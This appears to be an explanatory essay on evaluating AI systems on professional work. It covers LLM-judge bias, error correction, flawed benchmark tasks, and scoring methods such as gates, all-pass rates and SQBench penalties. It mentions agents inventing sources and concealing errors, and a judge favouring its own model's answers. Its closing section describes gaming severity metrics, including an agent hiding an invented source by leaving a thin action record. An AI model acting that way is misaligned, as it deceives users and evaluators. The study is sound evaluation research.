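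That is less impressive than it sounds, because graders would sometimes agree by chance. Two graders would agree 53% of the time if they ignored the work and picked verdicts at random, in the proportions of wins, ties and losses that OpenAI later reported for GPT-5.

Disagreement between experts can bias a win rate as well as make it noisier. Suppose there are no ties, each comparison has a right answer, and each expert finds it independently with the same probability. Agreement of 70.8% would then mean that each expert is right about 82% of the time. A model that deserved to win 20% of its comparisons would appear to win 31%, and one that deserved to win 80% would appear to win 69%. Mistaken verdicts would move win rates toward 50%, so weak systems would look better than they are and strong ones worse. But many comparisons may have no right answer. One expert may value brevity and another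 detail, and in that case the measured win rate fairly summarizes the profession's divided preferences.

### LLM judges

GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, only five points below the experts' agreement with each other. But this figure is an average over models of varying quality, and the grader agreed with experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably, for reasons such as having no internet access, and they do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

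FrontierFinance's LLM judge, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave scores that were much too high. Its averages on all 25 tasks were about 17 points above the human graders' for GPT-5.4 and 21 points above for Opus 4.6. People graded only ten of the tasks, but that difference can't explain the whole gap. The judge gave Opus 4.6 an average of 91.7% on its five discounted cash flow models, two of which human graders scored at 58.7% and 61.1%. Even if the other three had deserved full marks, the average would have been only 84%.

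The judge, which was based on Sonnet 4.6, also gave that model a higher score than Opus 4.6. The researchers saw signs of significant bias in this and excluded Sonnet from part of their analysis.

Detailed rubrics raised the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores to 0.62, from 0.20 with only general instructions. Someone without financial expertise wrote the general instructions, so part of the improvement may come from the rubric writer's knowledge rather than the rubric format. If the correlations come from the 20 AI workbooks that people graded, the 95% interval for the 0.62 figure is about 0.26 to 0.84. Even with the rubrics, the judge's scores were far too high.

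### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

An imperfect judge distorts a failure rate in a predictable way. If the true rate of severe errors is r, the judge detects a share c of them, and it raises a false alarm on a share f of the other work, the measured rate is

m = rc + (1 − r)f.

Suppose 2% of deliverables contain a severe error. A strict judge that detects 90% of them and raises false alarms on 5% of sound work would report a rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. A lenient judge that detects 60% and raises false alarms on 0.1% of sound work would report 1.3%, about a third below the true rate.

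*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to accuracy. In its example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. It would score a system with 40% accuracy at 54%, and one with 95% accuracy at 87%. Scores on professional-task benchmarks are usually below 75%, so a judge like this would overstate the accuracy of most systems.

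Evaluators can reverse the distortion if they know c and f, which they can estimate by having people grade a sample of the same work. The corrected rate is

r = (m − f) / (c − f).

For the strict judge, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. Lee and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from the human-graded sample.

For rare errors, that uncertainty can be large relative to the error rate itself. If the strict judge's false alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be 3.1%, and if it were 6%, the corrected rate would be 0.8%. Estimating a 5% false alarm rate to within one point takes about 1,800 deliverables that people have already checked and found sound. It may take less work to have people check every deliverable the judge flags, which would remove the false alarms but wouldn't find the errors the judge missed.

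The correction can also make comparisons between models misleading, because a judge may make different mistakes on different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied c − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On a set of biology exam questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from a Qwen model but only 0.09 on answers from a Gemma model. In Fiedler's tests, a correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates on both models could identify the wrong model as more accurate with high confidence. Exam answers are much simpler than professional deliverables, but the GDPval grader's agreement with experts is similarly uneven.

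Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and publishing them. This takes more human grading, which LLM judges were meant to reduce. It also treats the human verdict as correct, which is hard to justify where experts agree only 71% of the time.

### Faulty tasks

Sometimes the grader applies the criteria correctly but the task itself is flawed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, missing tools or files, and unfair grading. In one example, the task is to sort some records, but the test accepts only one order, which the instructions never mention. The agent called an issue major if even an expert could not work out from the instructions what would pass.

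The agent reported major issues in 25.7% of all tasks and 38.4% of professional ones (445 of 1,160). The professional figure depends partly on one oil and gas benchmark, where the agent flagged 144 of 200 tasks. Without that benchmark, the professional figure is 31%.

People checked 56 of the auditing agent's major findings, fully confirming 73% of them and at least partly confirming 91%. The agent also missed 7 of the 21 issues that the maintainers of a programming benchmark had independently fixed. The true share of faulty professional tasks could therefore be somewhat lower or higher than 38.4%, but it is unlikely to be negligible.

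In GDPval, the agent reported major issues in 80 of the 220 published tasks, while GDPval's own experts rated 89% of the tasks well specified. Both could be right if many of the issues concern files or grading rather than the instructions. The experts may also have filled gaps in the instructions from their knowledge of the job without noticing. Such gaps probably hurt the AI system more than the human, because the human deliverable came from the person who wrote the request and knew what it meant.

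Removing flagged tasks usually raises scores. When Wang and colleagues removed tasks with major or minor issues from DABstep, a data analysis benchmark, the average score rose by about 12.8 points and some rankings changed. Part of such an increase could come from the test becoming easier, because complicated tasks are both harder and more likely to contain a fault.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 16 of them, the agent had completed the task but the checking program had rejected its work. In another seven, the task was impossible. For example, one task asked for the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery. In total, 23 of the 150 recorded failures (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%.

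The rate of wrong verdicts differed between benchmarks, and one that checks database records had none in its 24 runs. The rate also depended on who was judging. On 104 runs, including all those that two AI annotators had disputed, the share marked as wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% for one AI annotator to 20.2% for one group of people.

Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their result can't show whether the benchmarks' success rates are too low overall. Suppose a benchmark reports 60% success, and its checker wrongly rejected 10.7% of the recorded failures, as in the audit. Correcting those would raise the success rate to about 64%. But if the checker also wrongly accepted about 7% of the recorded successes, the true rate would still be about 60%.

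Failures wrongly graded as successes matter more for severe errors, because silent failures are often graded this way. The results of BABA-Bench and FINCosmos suggest that these mistakes can be common when a grader looks only at the outcome. An audit that reviews only failures will tend to make AI systems look better, however carefully the auditors work, because it can change failures to successes but not successes to failures.

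## Ways to report severity, variance and systemic errors

After grading a system's work, an evaluator must choose which figures to publish. Benchmarks use several methods besides a plain average, and each discards different information.

| Method | Rule | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Work that fails an essential requirement scores zero | How much work is valid | Severe faults that nobody listed as essential |
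| All-pass rate | Only work that meets every criterion counts | How often work needs no correction | Whether a failure is a typo or a disaster |
| Severity-weighted score | Worse faults cost more points | A total that reflects severity | Whether points went on one severe fault or many mild ones |
| Penalties | Named kinds of fault cost fixed amounts | Which kinds of fault occur | Differences between results that score zero |
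| Outcome table | Count the results at each level of severity | How often each level occurs | Which faults recur, and whether they vary between runs |

### Gates and all-pass rates

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* tests AI systems on the kind of questions that junior bank analysts answer from company filings. Each question has a set of checks weighted by severity. Some checks are dealbreakers, which cover facts or numbers that any satisfactory answer must contain. An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores zero, and any other answer gets the weighted average of its checks. Vals AI runs each model three times and publishes the average score with its standard error, along with an all-pass rate.

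In version 2, since replaced by version 2.1, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best partial-credit score, 65.4%. Vals AI gives the best all-pass rate as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another. If the higher figure is Argon's, about 44% of its answers had some fault, and those answers earned 22% of the available marks on average. That average could mean that about 35% of all answers failed a dealbreaker and most of the other faulty answers missed only trivial points, or that no answer failed a dealbreaker and the faulty ones were all poor. Publishing the share of answers that failed a dealbreaker would distinguish these two cases.

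The legal AI company Harvey gives no partial credit on its benchmark. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks with more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task. In one task, an agent searches the files of a $458 million acquisition for contract terms that take effect when the company changes hands, and writes a memo for the deal team. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine planted issues, and the memo must meet all of them to get credit. Grupen and colleagues argue that a memo that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the economics of the deal or surface after it closes.

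Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* reports results on 120 private tasks from Harvey, with the share of criteria met beside the all-pass rate.

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Wonder Full (Meta) | 96.1% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 4 Max (Alibaba) | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Muse Ember (Meta) | 95.5% | 25.0% |

Qwen 4 Max scores higher than Muse Ember on criteria but lower on tasks. The difference on tasks is four or five out of 120, so it could easily be chance. The large gap between the two columns is not chance and comes mostly from the length of the rubrics. If the private tasks also average 60 criteria, Argon would complete only about 10% of tasks if its misses were spread at random. It completed 27%, so its misses are probably concentrated in particular tasks.

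Harvey's argument for the all-pass rule is convincing when the failure is a missed risk, but its rubrics also include formatting choices. Neither column shows how many failures were missed risks and how many were formatting errors.

An all-pass rule also magnifies grading mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria that a memo meets, a perfect memo with 60 criteria passes only 55% of the time. Faulty criteria have a similar effect. Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private set before the latest results. At about 0.2% of all criteria, they barely affected the share of criteria met but could have made up to 17 of the 120 tasks impossible to pass.

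### Explicit penalties

Sun (2026), in *SQBench*, scores the completeness of the work and then subtracts penalties for ten kinds of fault. Completion runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the work meets its functional requirements. The final score is

performance = max(0, completion − penalties).

| Kind of fault | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Deceiving the user, for example by concealing an error | 1.0 |
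| Overstepping limits on authorisation, privacy or safety | 1.0 |
| Inventing facts or sources | 0.8 |
| Stopping early or losing sight of the goal | 0.6 |
| Overconfidence, or failing to ask for help | 0.6 |
| Ignoring or inventing the results of a tool | 0.5 |
| Mixing up tasks, files or entities | 0.5 |
| Breaking format or other explicit instructions | 0.4 |
| Inefficiency or misuse of resources | 0.3 |
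| Leaving a process that nobody can audit | 0.2 |

A "strict pass" requires full completion and no penalty. In one task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a market research report that met every functional requirement, including having source links. Several links were unverifiable and looked invented, so its performance fell from 1.0 to 0.2.

Sun ran 27 model configurations once each on 220 tasks. Of the 2,348 results that were functionally complete, 113 (4.8%) failed the strict pass. Of those 113, 92 failed for inefficiency, such as repeated failed attempts, and only five for invented facts or sources, so 4.8% is not the rate of dangerous work that looks finished. The breakdown by kind of fault is much more informative here than the strict pass rate.

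Invented facts and sources were much more common in incomplete work, which accounted for 185 of the 190 results containing them. The strict pass rate counts all 185 as failures, the same as an empty file. The performance score is little better for the worst results because it can't go below zero. An agent that does half the job and leaks private data gets the same zero as an agent that does nothing.

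The penalty sizes are also debatable. Work that breaks a format rule, wastes resources and leaves a poor audit trail loses 0.9, more than work with invented sources does. Sun acknowledges that nobody has calibrated the penalties against real harm, and that SQBench has no human results for comparison.

### The same results, ranked three ways

Suppose systems C and D each write ten tax memos, and each memo is graded on 20 one-point criteria. Seven of C's memos are flawless, and the other three lose one point each for relying on an invented court ruling, which is a dealbreaker. Two of D's memos are flawless, and the other eight lose three points each for ignoring the firm's required layout.

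| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless memos | 7 | 2 |
| Memos with layout faults | 0 | 8 |
| Memos with an invented ruling | 3 | 0 |
| Plain average | 98.5% | 88% |
| All-pass rate | **70%** | 20% |
| Partial credit with a gate | 70% | **88%** |
| SQBench penalties | **76%** | 68% |

C scores higher on the all-pass rate because it writes fewer faulty memos, but D scores higher with the gate because the three memos with invented rulings get zero, while memos with layout faults still lose only a few points.

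Under SQBench's rules, both kinds of fault leave completion at 1 and incur a penalty, so an invented ruling scores 0.2 and a layout fault scores 0.6. C wins again, even though the method is designed to penalize serious faults. D would win only if the penalty for an invented ruling were more than 2.67 times the penalty for a layout fault, and in SQBench it is twice as large. Raising the penalty for invented rulings would not change the result, because even an infinite penalty would only reduce those memos' scores to zero, and C would still lead by 70% to 68%.

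The three rows of counts at the top avoid this problem because readers can apply their own costs. If a layout fault takes $50 to fix and an invented ruling costs $5,000, C's errors cost an average of $1,500 per memo and D's cost $40. But counts don't remove the uncertainty of a small test. If the three invented rulings had fallen at random among the 20 memos, all three would have landed in C's memos about 11% of the time.

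### What Princeton researchers told NIST

The US standards agency NIST has drafted AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on benchmarking language models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the initial public draft until 31 March 2026. On that day, researchers at Princeton submitted advice based on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats repeated runs as a setting that evaluators can choose, mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It describes measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice suitable for high-stakes assessments. The researchers asked NIST to recommend that evaluators report how severe failures are, so the draft evidently had no such recommendation.

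Their main advice was to treat reliability as a separate objective from capability. Evaluators would then test for the same four qualities as the Princeton study: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They would report how much an agent's results vary between runs of each task, and how often and how badly it breaks the rules.

The researchers also wanted evaluators to state whether their results support using a system with human review or without it.

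They define reliability as independent of capability, though in their results more accurate agents tended to be more reliable. The better argument for making reliability a separate objective is that an evaluator who measures only accuracy can't tell which parts of reliability have lagged behind accuracy.

The researchers also warn that a wrong answer key can make an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. When they removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer service benchmark, nearly every agent's predictability score improved. They also asked NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a prerequisite for judging safety. In their own transcripts, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models, a recurring error that accuracy scores would not have shown.

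Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because improvements elsewhere could offset them. Suppose safety counted for a quarter of the score. An agent that did catastrophic harm on 1% of tasks would have a safety score of 0.99, so it would lose only 0.0025 overall. It could recover that by raising its consistency score by 0.01. The researchers instead treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

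Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), published in July for an international network of AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results. For evaluations of agents, it refers readers to AI 800-2 and to Rabanser and colleagues. Any final version of AI 800-2 may have a different number, because NIST's numbering may have changed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November draft about how much AI adds to what people can do, is numbered SP 2400-801.

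### A one-page report for FrontierFinance

Most of the figures that the Princeton researchers want would fit on one page. The table below shows them for the ten FrontierFinance tasks that people graded, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 77.2% (72.7 to 81.6) | 70.9% (64.2 to 77.6) | 61.8% (51.1 to 72.4) |
| Gap from experts on the same tasks | | 6.3 points (−1.6 to 14.1) | 15.4 points (4.7 to 26.0) |
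| Lowest score | 67.6%, Merck | 49.2%, Rackspace | 35.3%, Walgreens |
| Workbooks that needed rebuilding | 1 of 10 (0.3% to 45%) | 2 of 10 (3% to 56%) | 6 of 10 (26% to 88%) |
| Gate failures | Marked in red, no total | Marked in red, no total | Marked in red, no total |
| Recurring faults | Crude forecasting assumptions | Wrong references, hardcoded results, broken circular calculations, missing checks | Same list as GPT-5.4 |
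| Workbooks with each fault | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Time to repair the other workbooks | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Run-to-run variance | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Loss if someone had used the work | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Average time per task | 18.3 hours | 0.97 hours | 0.71 hours |
| Grader | Finance expert | Trained annotators, checked by an analyst | Trained annotators, checked by an analyst |

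The averages obscure how much further the models' scores fell on their worst workbooks. The experts' lowest score was about 10 points below their average, while GPT-5.4's was 22 below and Opus 4.6's was 26 below. These lowest scores are comparable because the experts and models did the same ten tasks. A system tested on 100 tasks would usually have a lower minimum than the same system tested on ten.

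*FrontierFinance* marks gate failures in red but gave no workbook a zero, so the row for gate failures is hard to interpret. Either a red mark does not always mean a zero, or no workbook failed a gate. A published count of gate failures would show which is true.

The most useful missing figure is the number of workbooks with each fault. If GPT-5.4 hardcoded results in nine workbooks rather than two, the fault would be a systemic error that a buyer could check for every time, not an occasional lapse. The graders had already read every workbook against a detailed rubric, so recording which faults each one had would have taken little extra time. Measuring run-to-run variance would take more work. A second run of the ten tasks would cost only about $150 per model at the benchmark's average prices, but someone would have to grade another ten workbooks.

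The human column also needs caveats. The experts were unpaid volunteers, and the researchers asked them not to use the plug-ins they would normally have, so professionals with their usual tools might do better. The experts also built the buyout models first, which probably made the lender models quicker to build because the two share much of the same logic.

### Objections

Severity weights are subjective, and experts who agree that an error is serious may still disagree about how serious. An unweighted score also involves a judgement, because it treats all errors as equally bad. Evaluators can show how much their choice of weights matters by trying others. Sun tried four alternative weightings of SQBench's three groups of tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked first under all four, and at least eight of the top ten stayed in the top ten, though the middle of the ranking changed. Sun did not report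 the same test for the penalties, which are more contentious. Where a ranking does depend on the weights, evaluators can publish the break-even point, such as the 2.67 in the memo example, and let readers decide whether their own weight would be above or below it. This doesn't help when experts disagree about whether an error is severe at all, so the evaluator should then publish their separate ratings.

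Leaderboards could add a column for failed dealbreakers beside each model's score, where Finance Agent already lists the cost, tokens and time per question. But they still have to sort by one number, which is all most readers will remember, and the best choice depends on the use. Someone who plans to send out work unread needs the rate of severe failures, while someone who checks and corrects everything may learn more from an average, provided that the points reflect how long each error takes to repair, as they are meant to in FrontierFinance's rubrics.

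The cost of expert grading is a more serious obstacle. Grading the FrontierFinance workbooks took over 50 hours of expert labour. Where experts already grade the work, asking them whether they would rebuild it adds very little cost. Where LLM judges do all the grading, expert severity ratings would be a new expense. An LLM judge may not be able to replace experts even if it usually agrees with them. In the investment banking test by Lau and colleagues, the judge agreed with human reviewers 88.2% of the time, while two human reviewers agreed with each other 84.6% of the time, according to The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*. But the rubrics averaged 150 criteria, so a judge that overlooked the one disqualifying fault in every deliverable could still agree with the experts on more than 99% of criteria.

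A compromise is to have an LLM judge grade every deliverable and experts rate the severity of errors in a random sample. A sample of fifty would be enough to reveal a common problem such as Opus 4.6's rebuild rate, but far too small to establish that severe errors are rare.

Developers can also game published severity metrics by training a model to satisfy the known dealbreakers and neglect everything else. Training on dealbreakers sometimes helps users, since a model trained to mention every filing deadline would be a better tax adviser even if its developer only wanted a higher score. It is harmful when the model avoids the penalty without avoiding the fault. SQBench penalises invented sources only when the work or the record of the agent's actions contains evidence of them. An agent that invents a source but leaves too thin a record to reveal it might lose 0.2 for opacity instead of 0.8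 for the invention. Evaluators can remove that incentive by penalising missing evidence at least as heavily as the fault it could conceal.

Evaluators usually guard against gaming by keeping their tasks secret. SQBench hides all its official tasks, and Vals AI reports Finance Agent results only on 450 private questions. But outsiders can't check hidden tasks for mistakes, as Sun acknowledges, and hidden tasks can contain them. Harvey, for example, removed 17 unsolvable criteria from its private set. Evaluators could let independent auditors inspect the hidden tasks, or publish old tasks when they replace them.
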